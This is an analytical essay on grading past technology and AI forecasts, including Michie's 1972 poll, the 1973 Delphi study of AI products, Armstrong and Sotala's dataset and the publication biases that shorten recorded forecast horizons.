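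About 45 percent of the forecasts were judged correct. The figure was about 80 percent for computers and communication, and below about 50 percent for every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the steadily falling cost and rising power of computing, trends that were already under way in 1967 and that forecasters could extend. The panel gave some of its best ratings to worldwide high-capacity communication and the "pervasive business use of computers". It gave two of its four worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years.

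If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, the average was 2 and the forecast counted as accurate, although half the panel thought it had not happened. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper but doubts that it affected the overall result much. A bigger problem is that the scale mixes two questions, whether something happened and how impressive it was to predict, so a judge who thought a forecast true but obvious had no suitable number to give.

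Another of the four worst-rated forecasts was correct if read literally. Kahn and Wiener predicted the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, among other things. Between 1965 and 1988, the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear charges for civilian purposes, including digging a reservoir and increasing the flow of oil and gas wells. The panel presumably either took the forecast to mean that the practice would become normal or found the idea appalling, but it is unclear from the published rating which.

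The eight experts also differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred. Muehlhauser points out that they agreed most on plainly worded items, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Adding more judges cannot make an item clearer, but their disagreement reveals vagueness that a single confident grader would have hidden.

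Muehlhauser observes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so there are no outside estimates to help judge whether 45 percent is a good score. The score can still be compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that for each item a responsible person could be found who thought it very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This might mean that they expected more than 90 of the innovations to happen, or only that they considered more than 90 of them likely.

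Muehlhauser settles on the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener rated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour correspond to a probability of 83 percent, so items on the main list should be likelier than that, and he therefore calls the pair hugely overconfident. The argument is clever but relies heavily on an offhand remark about betting odds. Even if they had meant only 65 percent, they would still have been too confident. Their best defence is that the preface says the book is not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but this is hard to reconcile with a list of 100 innovations described as very likely.

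Arb Research tried a different scheme in 2022. It collected about a third of the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and paid contractors to score the hundreds of predictions in it. Scorers rated difficulty separately from truth, on a scale from what everybody already knew to predictions with no trend behind them. This improved on Albright's scale. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. Some of Heinlein's successes were easy, such as predicting that there would be no time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

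Arb offered readers small payments for corrections, and the arguments that followed were mostly about interpretation. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, taking Heinlein to mean travel for the masses. One reader objected that Heinlein had written it eight years before Sputnik and was plainly right. The context favours Arb, because the surrounding passage is about a couple's elderly aunt retiring to the moon. The same reader had a stronger case about Heinlein's claim that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it correct, apparently because of autopilots, and agreed to change it to ambiguous. The reader thought it was wrong, and that seems to be the better judgment, since human controllers still direct air traffic.

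The three writers rarely stated how confident they were, so Arb could not test whether they knew which of their predictions were shaky. The hit rate also shows little without the difficulty ratings. For example, Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mainly because Caplan bet against other people's rash predictions and made very conservative ones of his own.

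Luu's best-known result concerns Kurzweil's predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had written that 115 of 147 were correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. That makes 86 percent, or 78 percent without the late ones. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found 7 percent correct, a gap too large to be explained by the allowance for lateness. Luu attributes Kurzweil's failures mainly to his assumption that growth would be exponential or faster in almost every field. Luu also accuses him of "rounding up" figures to make growth look faster than it is. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Luu is a severe judge and worked alone, so the 7 percent figure should not be treated as definitive. But Kurzweil, who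 had a reputation at stake, had himself claimed the 86 percent figure.

Which sentences are judged matters as much as who judges them. In 1964 Asimov published an essay imagining a visit to the World's Fair of 2014. Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* concluded that he had found technology relatively easy to foresee and human nature much harder. His prediction that robots in 2014 would be neither common nor very good seems shrewd on its own, but Gizmodo found wild optimism about technology a few paragraphs later. A judge can avoid quoting selectively by collecting all the forecasts before scoring any of them. Mullins describes how the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology did this when Open Philanthropy asked it to analyse at least 400 forecasts from 17 documents. It began by extracting the forecasts and recording each one's time frame and method.

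### When "real" intelligence keeps moving

AI researchers have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new success by saying that it was not thinking. If the complaint is fair, no forecast of intelligent machines can ever count as having come true, because sceptics will always redefine intelligence to exclude what the latest program can do.

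The complaint is only partly fair in the case of chess, the usual example. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could do nothing else, and few people thought it had reached that core. Their change of mind was reasonable, since they had learned that a machine could play superb chess without most of the abilities that go with it in people. But it would have been unreasonable to deny that the chess forecast had finally come true, because the forecast was about whether a machine could do the task, not what doing it would reveal about intelligence.

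RAND's automation panel met a similar difficulty while it was still making its forecasts. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

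The final version of the question is much easier to grade, and the panel agreed about it much more closely. But it describes a much smaller achievement, since a machine could score 150 on an IQ test and be far from the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel was still too optimistic, because programs that could read a general test of this kind and answer most of it arrived only in the 2020s. Citing the 1990 median as an expert forecast of superhuman intelligence confuses the last question with the first.

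Fixed tests can also show that sceptics were wrong. In 2013 the AI researcher Hector Levesque discussed this sentence: "The ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." People know at once that "it" means the table, and that it would mean the ball if "styrofoam" were changed to "granite". Levesque thought it far from clear how learning from large amounts of data would help a machine with such questions. DiMarco (2023), in *Fifty years of Social Issues in Computing, and the Impact of AI*, asked GPT-4 about both versions. It got them right and gave sensible reasons, and DiMarco declared the problem solved.

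Two questions with two possible answers each are a weak test, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Levesque's examples had also been in print for ten years, so they could have been in GPT-4's training data. The conclusion was still sound, because by 2019 language models were already correctly answering about 90 percent of a published set of 273 questions of this type. Sceptics can no longer cite such questions as something machines cannot answer, though they can still argue that answering them takes less understanding than Levesque supposed.

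Judging forecasts too leniently is the opposite fault, and it usually attracts less notice because it is kinder. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short, light-hearted RAND article, looks back at RAND's own 1964 study. It lists language translators among the predictions that came true, without mentioning when the study's panels had expected them. It judges the panels' population forecast more strictly, as a miss of about 80 years, because the world was already close to the 8 billion people they had expected in 2100. By the same rule, the translators would also have been a miss.

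Bauman judges the strangest forecasts even more generously. The science panel's median date for breeding intelligent apes and dolphins for low-grade labour was 2020. Bauman replies that navies were already training marine mammals to find mines in 1964. They were, but training animals is different from breeding more intelligent ones, and something already happening in 1964 cannot make a forecast for 2020 come true. Bauman also reports that a panellist predicted lifting enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity, but the panellists were asked only about controlling gravity. Gordon and Helmer added the floating troops in a column of possible military uses, which they labelled as their own extrapolation.

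## Scoring the 1972 poll and the 1973 expert study

Two groups of AI experts made forecasts in the early 1970s that can now be graded. In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when a machine would have the intelligence of an adult human. At about the same time, four researchers in California asked 41 AI experts when they expected particular products, such as a typewriter that takes dictation. Michie's respondents forecast decades ahead and did reasonably well. The experts in the California study mostly forecast about ten years ahead, which ought to be easier, but more than half of the dates graded below were over twenty years too early.

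### What the poll asked

Michie wanted an objective way to predict progress in machine intelligence but wrote that none existed, so he collected opinions. He described his respondents as working "in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He did not say how he chose them or how many others declined. AI Impacts was unsure whether he had run the poll himself, but Powell's account of the Lake Como questionnaire indicates that he had.

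The respondents chose from five estimates of how many years it would take to build such a machine. Michie printed the results only as a graph. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post by Stuart on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives the counts.

| Answer | Date implied | People | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
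| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 37 | 59% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | 63 | 100% |

The counts add up to 63, so four of the 67 respondents are missing. They may have skipped the question because they thought it was silly, or because they thought the answer was "never". Adding all four to the last row would raise its share only from 41 to 45 percent.

The coarse answer choices matter more, because someone who expected the machine in 35 years had to tick either 20 or 50. The middle answer of the 63 is "50 years", which AI Impacts takes as the median while warning that some people may have rounded up. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reads the same answer as a range from 20 to 50 years. When Stuart sorts other people's predictions into Michie's boxes, he puts those of 35 to 50 years under "50". If the real expectations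 of the 20 people who ticked "50 years" were spread evenly across Muehlhauser's range, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. With Stuart's range, it would be about 46 years, or 2018. The poll's median date could therefore be 2014, 2018 or 2022, depending on which expectations the "50 years" answer covered.

Muehlhauser also regrets that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Someone who chose 20 years might have been almost certain, or might have found 20 only slightly more plausible than 50, and no later scoring method can distinguish the two.

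Michie also asked about the risk of intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents thought that machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. These opinions had no dates attached, so nobody can yet say that they were wrong.

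### The score in 2015 and after 2022

When AI Impacts reviewed the poll in January 2015, the 17 answers of 10 or 20 years had failed and the other 46 were still open. AI Impacts observed that almost three quarters of the predictions had still not been shown wrong. That figure is striking for a field with a reputation for overoptimism, but it is also flattering, because 20 of the 46 predictions still had seven years to run and the other 26 were for "more than 50 years", which only an early arrival could have proved wrong.

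The 50-year answers fell due in 2022. Hardly anyone thinks human-level AI had arrived by the end of that year. ChatGPT, released that November, quickly became notorious for inventing references and getting simple arithmetic wrong. If human-level AI had not arrived, the 37 answers out of 63 that gave a number of years were all too early, and the other 26 were right.

The 26 who were right do not deserve equal credit. Someone who expected the machine in 2030 and someone who never expected it would presumably both have ticked the last box, so both are scored as fully correct.

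Another way to grade the poll is to treat the group as a single forecaster, and the share of respondents who expected human-level AI by a given year as its probability for that year. The group gave human-level AI a 27 percent chance of arriving by 1992 and a 59 percent chance by 2022. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The group scores 0.27² ≈ 0.07 for 1992, which is good, and 0.587² ≈ 0.34 for 2022, which is worse than the 0.25 baseline. These scores are only a rough guide, because a share of people is not a probability. If the 37 people who expected human-level AI by 2022 were each only slightly more than half sure, the group as a whole was less than 59 percent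 confident.

AI Impacts reports that almost all the surveys between 1972 and 2015 produced a shorter median forecast for human-level AI than Michie's poll, typically thirty to forty years. Four decades after that poll, some survey respondents still gave human-level AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2022. Michie's group was more cautious after about fifteen years of AI research than these later respondents were after fifty.

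### Has human-level AI arrived?

The tally of 37 too early and 26 right stays the same whether or not human-level AI exists today, but the size of the 50-year group's error depends on it. If the systems of 2025 or 2026 qualify, the group was off by three or four years in 50, an error of 6 to 8 percent, which would be excellent for a long-range forecast. If they don't qualify, the error is already larger and grows every year.

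The main argument that it has arrived is the difficulty of the problems AI now solves. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions, including Erdős's unit distance problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. Very few adults could do even one. AI agents also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

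Results on everyday professional work are less impressive. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

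Many forecasters also think the biggest step is still ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, assuming it happens this century.

All of these tests are harder than the one Michie set. Most adults could not do Epoch's work to Epoch's standard, and nobody is among the top tenth of professionals in every occupation. In his questionnaire, Michie asked only about intelligence "approximating" an adult's. It is hard to deny that the best systems of 2026 meet that description. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already amounted to artificial general intelligence.

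A strict judge can reply that no adult has such odd gaps in ability. A new employee who could do research mathematics could normally also tell which of her results mattered. This is a good objection if human-level AI means a machine as capable as an adult across intellectual work, and by that definition the systems of late 2026 still fall short. But the respondents should be judged on the question Michie asked them. On that question the 50-year group was nearly right, and anyone who ticked the last box but had several centuries in mind was much further off than the score suggests.

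### Forty-one experts and a list of products

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reprinted the results of Michie's poll. AI Impacts later noticed that a database of AI predictions had apparently counted the poll a second time under their names. The four researchers, who worked at Lockheed and SRI, considered machines "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought. In their own study, they instead wanted to know what AI might be used for in the meantime.

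*Intelligent machines are on the way* (IEEE Spectrum, 1974) describes a workshop in San Francisco where engineers assessed a list of 21 hypothetical products. The engineers had to imagine that they were consultants to a firm called International Artificial Intelligence Products, whose board was choosing its first product line. They agreed that at least thirteen of the products were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. One of the thirteen was a "machine-animal symbiont", which would use an animal's visual system and brain to improve a machine, but nobody was selling one by the end of the 1980s.

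At the same time, the four ran a Delphi study, as RAND had in 1964. They tested a draft questionnaire on experts at SRI and Delphi specialists at two nearby firms, and changed several items in response. They then gave the revised version to 41 AI experts, including members of the council behind the field's main international conference. Over three rounds, the experts estimated when a prototype and a commercial version of each product would appear, and judged whether its possible uses and effects were likely and desirable.

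The researchers acknowledged that the three rounds took each expert about five hours, which few could spare. They also said that some experts disliked part or all of the approach but did not think it was worth the effort to argue, so they answered half-heartedly.

The experts' ratings of their own expertise troubled the researchers most. Such ratings are meant to give more weight to people who know a subject well. But an authority on speech recognition may modestly choose the middle of the scale, and so may a beginner who has read two papers on it. The ratings did cluster around "moderately expert", so the answers of real experts counted for too little and those of novices for too much. The researchers tried to correct for this with a technique from the Institute for the Future, but did not believe there was any valid way to overcome the problem.

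Michie evidently thought well of the study. Powell found his plan for an Edinburgh University course on machine intelligence, with a section on its social effects, in which the 1973 paper was the only preliminary reading. She notes that the paper describes a "strong mood of optimism" among the experts.

### Grading nine of the forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a score for these forecasts, so the grades in the table are new, and other judges may dispute several of them. They cover the nine products that IEEE Spectrum illustrated and use prototype dates because the article gives no commercial dates. A prototype counts from the year somebody demonstrated a working system that broadly fitted the magazine's description, even if it handled only one subject or kind of job. In the calculations, "late 1970s" means 1978, "early 1980s" means 1982 and "mid-1980s" means 1985.

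| Product | Prototype expected | First system that fits | Year | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-response order taker | About 1980 | Bell Labs' airline reservations by voice | 1980 | 0 |
| Industrial robot that can see | About 1980 | General Motors' CONSIGHT, which picked parts off a conveyor | About 1980 | 0 |
| Automatic identification | Late 1970s | Fingerprint searches by the Japanese police | 1982 | 4 |
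| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | GLADYS, which questioned Glasgow patients about indigestion | About 1984 | 4 |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that students talked to | 2004 | 22 |
| Universal game player | By 1980 | Entrants in Stanford's first general game-playing contest | 2005 | 25 |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Carmat's self-adjusting heart | 2013 | 28 |
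| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | Microsoft's speech recogniser | 2016 | 31 |
| Automated intelligence system | Early 1980s | AI agents that search and sift the web to answer a question | About 2025 | 43 |

Four of the nine prototypes appeared within five years of the expected date, and the other five were more than twenty years late. Only two were on time. If the dates were medians, as they usually are in a Delphi study, about half of the nine should have been on time. If each had an independent, even chance of being on time, there would be a 9 percent chance of two or fewer, so the low count could just be bad luck. Delays of 25, 31 and 43 years are much harder to attribute to luck.

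Some of the grades depend on a forecast's exact wording. The talking typewriter had to both keep up with normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist. Dragon's software, on sale by 1997, could take dictation at normal speed but made many more mistakes than a typist. In 2016, Microsoft's system matched the accuracy of professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. If speed were the only requirement, the typewriter would count as 12 years late instead of 31.

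The grade for the artificial heart also depends on how lenient the judge is. In 1982 surgeons in Utah gave Barney Clark a mechanical heart, and he lived for 112 days. Technicians adjusted the large external machine that drove it, so it was hardly the computer-controlled organ in the magazine, but a lenient judge could call the forecast three years early. With lenient grades for both the heart and the typewriter, five of the nine prototypes appear within five years of their dates, and three are still more than twenty years late.

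Other grades are already generous. The Bell Labs system had a vocabulary of little more than a hundred words, and a telephone service that recognised the names of thousands of shares did not arrive until the mid-1990s. ITSPOKE could discuss only a small set of physics problems. The magazine's game player was supposed to learn a new game the way a person does, whereas the programs at Stanford received the rules in formal logic. The fingerprint system produced a shortlist that human examiners then checked, and reliable face recognition took another thirty years, but the system passes because the magazine's description covered voices, fingerprints or faces.

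The four successes were fairly short steps from existing technology. IEEE Spectrum reported in 1974 that existing order takers could handle about 500 items, that interactive programs were already returning diagnoses from symptoms and test results, and that General Motors had used a camera to line up a wheel with its studs. Most of the failures required a machine to follow ordinary language or deal with a subject that nobody had programmed into it by hand. The artificial heart is an exception, because its delay had more to do with medicine and materials than with AI.

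The researchers had described these obstacles a page or two after the dates. They wrote that a computer could not find its own best way of representing a problem, and that theorem-proving programs slowed down as they acquired more facts because they could not ignore irrelevant ones. To show how much knowledge language requires, they gave an example about a car running over a toy in a driveway, in which "it" refers first to the accident, then to the toy and then to the driveway. A reader who ignored the dates and sorted the nine products by these obstacles could have picked out most of the late ones. The researchers also wrote that they were especially conscious of a tendency to overestimate what was possible in the near future, but this awareness did not help their forecasts much.

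### The case against Delphi

In April 1974, three months before the IEEE Spectrum article, RAND published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), an attack on the Delphi method, which RAND had invented. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works and recommended that companies and governments stop using the conventional form of the method until somebody validated it experimentally. He argued that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, that vague questions led to ambiguous results, and that the feedback between rounds produced agreement by suggestion. He also complained that Delphi studies accepted snap judgments on complex issues and presented raw opinion as systematic prediction.

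Some of this criticism fits the California study well. If its Delphi questionnaire covered all 21 products, five hours works out at about 14 minutes per product across all three rounds. In that time an expert had to estimate two dates and consider the product's uses and its effects on society, so "snap judgment" seems a fair description. The trouble with self-rated expertise is also relevant to Sackman's point about laymen, because without a way to tell experts from novices, the study cannot show that expertise improved the answers.

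Sackman mainly demanded that researchers tie Delphi questions to outcomes that outsiders could verify. He did not do this himself. He based his case on the design of the studies rather than on whether their forecasts came true, and he admitted that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". He also did not compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting methods. He preferred a rigorous questionnaire designed by social scientists trained in psychological measurement. This would measure people's opinions about 1985 more accurately, but those opinions could still be wrong.

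The grades above support Sackman's distrust of the forecasts, but they don't show that the Delphi method was to blame. The 41 experts might have been just as optimistic on an ordinary questionnaire. Michie's poll was an ordinary questionnaire, and its respondents did better, but they were forecasting a much more distant goal. A fair comparison would have needed two similar groups answering the same questions, with only one group receiving feedback.

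In *Should we trust the oracle?*, the market researcher Kreling (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had turned out to be too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the whole project. Only eight years had passed, so the review could properly test the shorter forecasts but not the longer ones. People usually have a motive to judge their own predictions leniently, which makes this unfavourable verdict easier to believe, though people already fed up with a project may not be lenient.

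## Allowing for the forecasts that were forgotten

People still quote Simon's forecast of twenty years and Minsky's disputed forecast of three to eight, but few remember Michie's poll of 63 people, whose median answer was 50 years. The famous quotations make the researchers of that time seem rasher than they were, because bold forecasts get published and repeated while many cautious people never name a date. Any list of failed forecasts also contains too many short ones, because a ten-year forecast can fail long before a fifty-year one.

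### Why cautious forecasts go missing

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon their authors expected human-level AI. Claude Shannon came close to giving a view in 1963, when he wrote that the problem of machines growing smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. This was a sensible forecast, but it can't be plotted on a chart of predicted dates because Shannon didn't give one.

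AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons why people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. Authors prefer to write what they think others don't already believe. AI expected in ten years is more worrying than AI expected in a hundred, so authors and publishers take more interest in it. And people who expect rapid progress in a field are more likely to join it, which makes expert opinion more optimistic even before anything is published.

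The choice of subject can have the same effect. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, since it will be part of the world they describe. The other five will probably leave it out. Someone who later searches the books will find five forecasts, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

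Collectors can also introduce bias by recording only part of what people said. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. An early collection of forecasts included Kurzweil's side of the bet and omitted Kapor's. It also contained several forecasts of exactly 70 years, from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors had recorded only the "within 70 years" answers, so the 70-year figure came from the question rather than from anyone's expectations.

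Some sceptics spoke up, but they tended to claim that AI was impossible. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post about the same collection, that such claims were common in the early days of computing but are missing from his charts because they had no date. He found no forecast from before the 1990s with a horizon of more than fifty years. John McCarthy's "five to 500 years", from 1977, was evidently not among the dated forecasts, because Armstrong usually replaced a range with its midpoint, which would have made McCarthy's horizon 252 years.

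### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 dated forecasts in a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute worked on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know when such AI might arrive.

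To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to a single date. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged, because there were about as many of one kind as of the other. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he judged from the context whether they meant a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he invited others to make their own estimates and admitted that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

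The most striking pattern was that many forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away, a range usually described as "15 to 25". These made up 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39 percent). The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death.

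Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their horizons were similar to those of the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts probably had the same biases and errors as the failed ones. For example, if people in 1965 said "about twenty years" and were wrong, and people in 2010 still said "about twenty years", the later group had apparently learned little in the 45 years between.

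However, a constant horizon can also be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it still has not arrived after 23 years is 0.97²³, or just under a half, so this person could give a median of about 23 years every year without making a mistake. In 1957, they would have given about a 19 percent chance that it would still not exist in 2012. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable expectations look the same as time passes, though most people would presumably lower their yearly estimate after decades of failure.

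The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found no column in the published data for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast *relied on* expert authority, and they agreed with her diagnosis. Five people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. The comparison also counted Brad Darrach, the Life reporter, as an expert and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter as a non-expert.

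Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by occupation. Forecasts with horizons of 10 to 25 years made up 54 percent of those from researchers working specifically on general, human-level AI, 47 percent of those from futurists, 27 percent of those from other AI researchers and 13 percent of those from everyone else. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 15, 22 and 8 forecasts, so one different answer in the smallest group would change its figure by more than 12 points. Still, people with a special interest in human-level AI seem to have been the most likely to name a date about twenty years away.

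### Why failed forecasts look short

AI Impacts objected to drawing conclusions about recent forecasts from failed ones. To see the problem, suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009 somebody makes three forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, one of 10 years, one of 20 and one of 30, and that it has not arrived by the start of 2010.

| Horizon | Forecasts made | Failed by the start of 2010 | Still open |
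|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 years | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Mean horizon | 20 years | 13.3 years | 23.3 years |

The ten-year forecasts made from 1980 to 1999 have failed, as have the twenty-year forecasts made from 1980 to 1989. No thirty-year forecast is due until 2010. The failed forecasts therefore have a mean horizon of (20 × 10 + 10 × 20) ÷ 30, or 13.3 years, compared with 20 years for all 90. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that people used to be more optimistic, although forecasting habits never changed in this example.

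If forecasting habits had stayed the same, Armstrong and Sotala should have found that the failed forecasts had shorter horizons than the rest. They found that the two groups looked alike, which suggests that later forecasters chose shorter horizons than earlier ones. In the invented case, it would take 180 more ten-year forecasts, all made in 2010, to bring the overall mean down to 13.3 years. This is twice the total number of forecasts made in the previous thirty years.

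Armstrong anticipated part of this objection. In his blog post he noticed that the failed forecasts included no very long ones, and explained that nobody in the collection had made any before the 1990s. That accounts for forecasts looking more than fifty years ahead, but not for a thirty-year forecast from 1985, which was not yet due when he wrote in 2012. The likeness is weak evidence either way, because the graphs were compared by eye and one contains only fifteen forecasts.

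A better comparison sorts all forecasts by when people made them, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this and found similar horizons in forecasts made before and after 2000. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Armstrong and Sotala were therefore roughly right that horizons had not changed much, at least among forecasts made within a couple of decades of each other, although their comparison with failed forecasts did not show it.

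Calculating a failure rate also requires waiting until every forecast in a group is due. In the invented case, that means the start of 2040, when the last thirty-year forecast expires. For real forecasts made before 1980, every horizon of up to 32 years had expired by the time Armstrong and Sotala wrote. The bias towards short failures therefore matters little for the best-known forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, whose deadlines passed long ago. Unpublished forecasts are a much bigger concern for that period.

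### Whose forecasts got collected

AI Impacts later cleaned the collection, reducing it from 95 entries to 65, as it explains in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed surveys, duplicates, some entries that weren't about general AI, and data that seemed to have been gathered in a biased way. If someone had made several predictions within ten years, it kept only one. It also added some missing forecasts.

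Cleaning the data did not make the collection more varied. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five of them before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, mostly on mailing lists about the future of technology. Another 23 came from people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Nils Nilsson.

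Muehlhauser's published counts contain an error, because he gives a total of 65 forecasts but his four figures add up to 75. The three named groups total 46, which is 71 percent of 65 but only 61 percent of 75, and he gives their share as about 70 percent. The 29 he gives for the remaining forecasts is therefore probably a slip for 19.

The searchers' own connections may explain why these groups are so prominent. MIRI commissioned the search and had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser thinks searchers who knew more people in machine learning might have found a quite different set of forecasts. He came across several that were missing from the collection.

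The collection is almost empty for the 1970s. It contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three compared trends in computer power with estimates of the power of the human brain. They do not show what AI researchers in general expected during the decade.

### Six early forecasts and the poll

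The cleaned collection contains six dated forecasts from before 1980, all with horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. AI Impacts took this as a sign that the early forecasters really were more optimistic.

The figure of 1 in 64 is slightly too low. It assumes the six forecasts were independent, but several of the early scientists knew each other and had the same hopes. If one of the six is the forecast that Life attributed to Minsky, a careful judge would drop it, leaving five forecasts and a chance of 1 in 32. Even so, it would be surprising if early and later public forecasts came from equally optimistic people.

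The poll makes it hard to extend this conclusion to the whole field. Only 17 of Michie's 63 respondents had answered 20 years or less. If a historian picked six respondents at random, the chance that all six would be among those 17 is about 1 in 5,500. Some who ticked "50 years" may have expected the machine in under 30, but even if a third of them did, the chance would be only about 1 in 500. The six public forecasters were clearly not typical of the people Michie asked.

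They may have differed partly because most of them wrote earlier, before the disappointments of the late 1960s. The best check is Good's 1970 forecast, made only two years before the poll. He expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 24 years, while the median respondent expected one merely as intelligent as an adult in about 50. Two years can hardly explain that gap. Good was at the optimistic end of his field, but the 17 most hopeful respondents would have found his date reasonable, or even a little late.

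Publicity probably explains part of the rest. To estimate its effect, AI Impacts compared seven more recent surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. In three cases the survey's median date was 7, 11 and 23 years later. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts concluded that publicity makes median dates earlier by somewhat less than a decade, but called this a very rough estimate.

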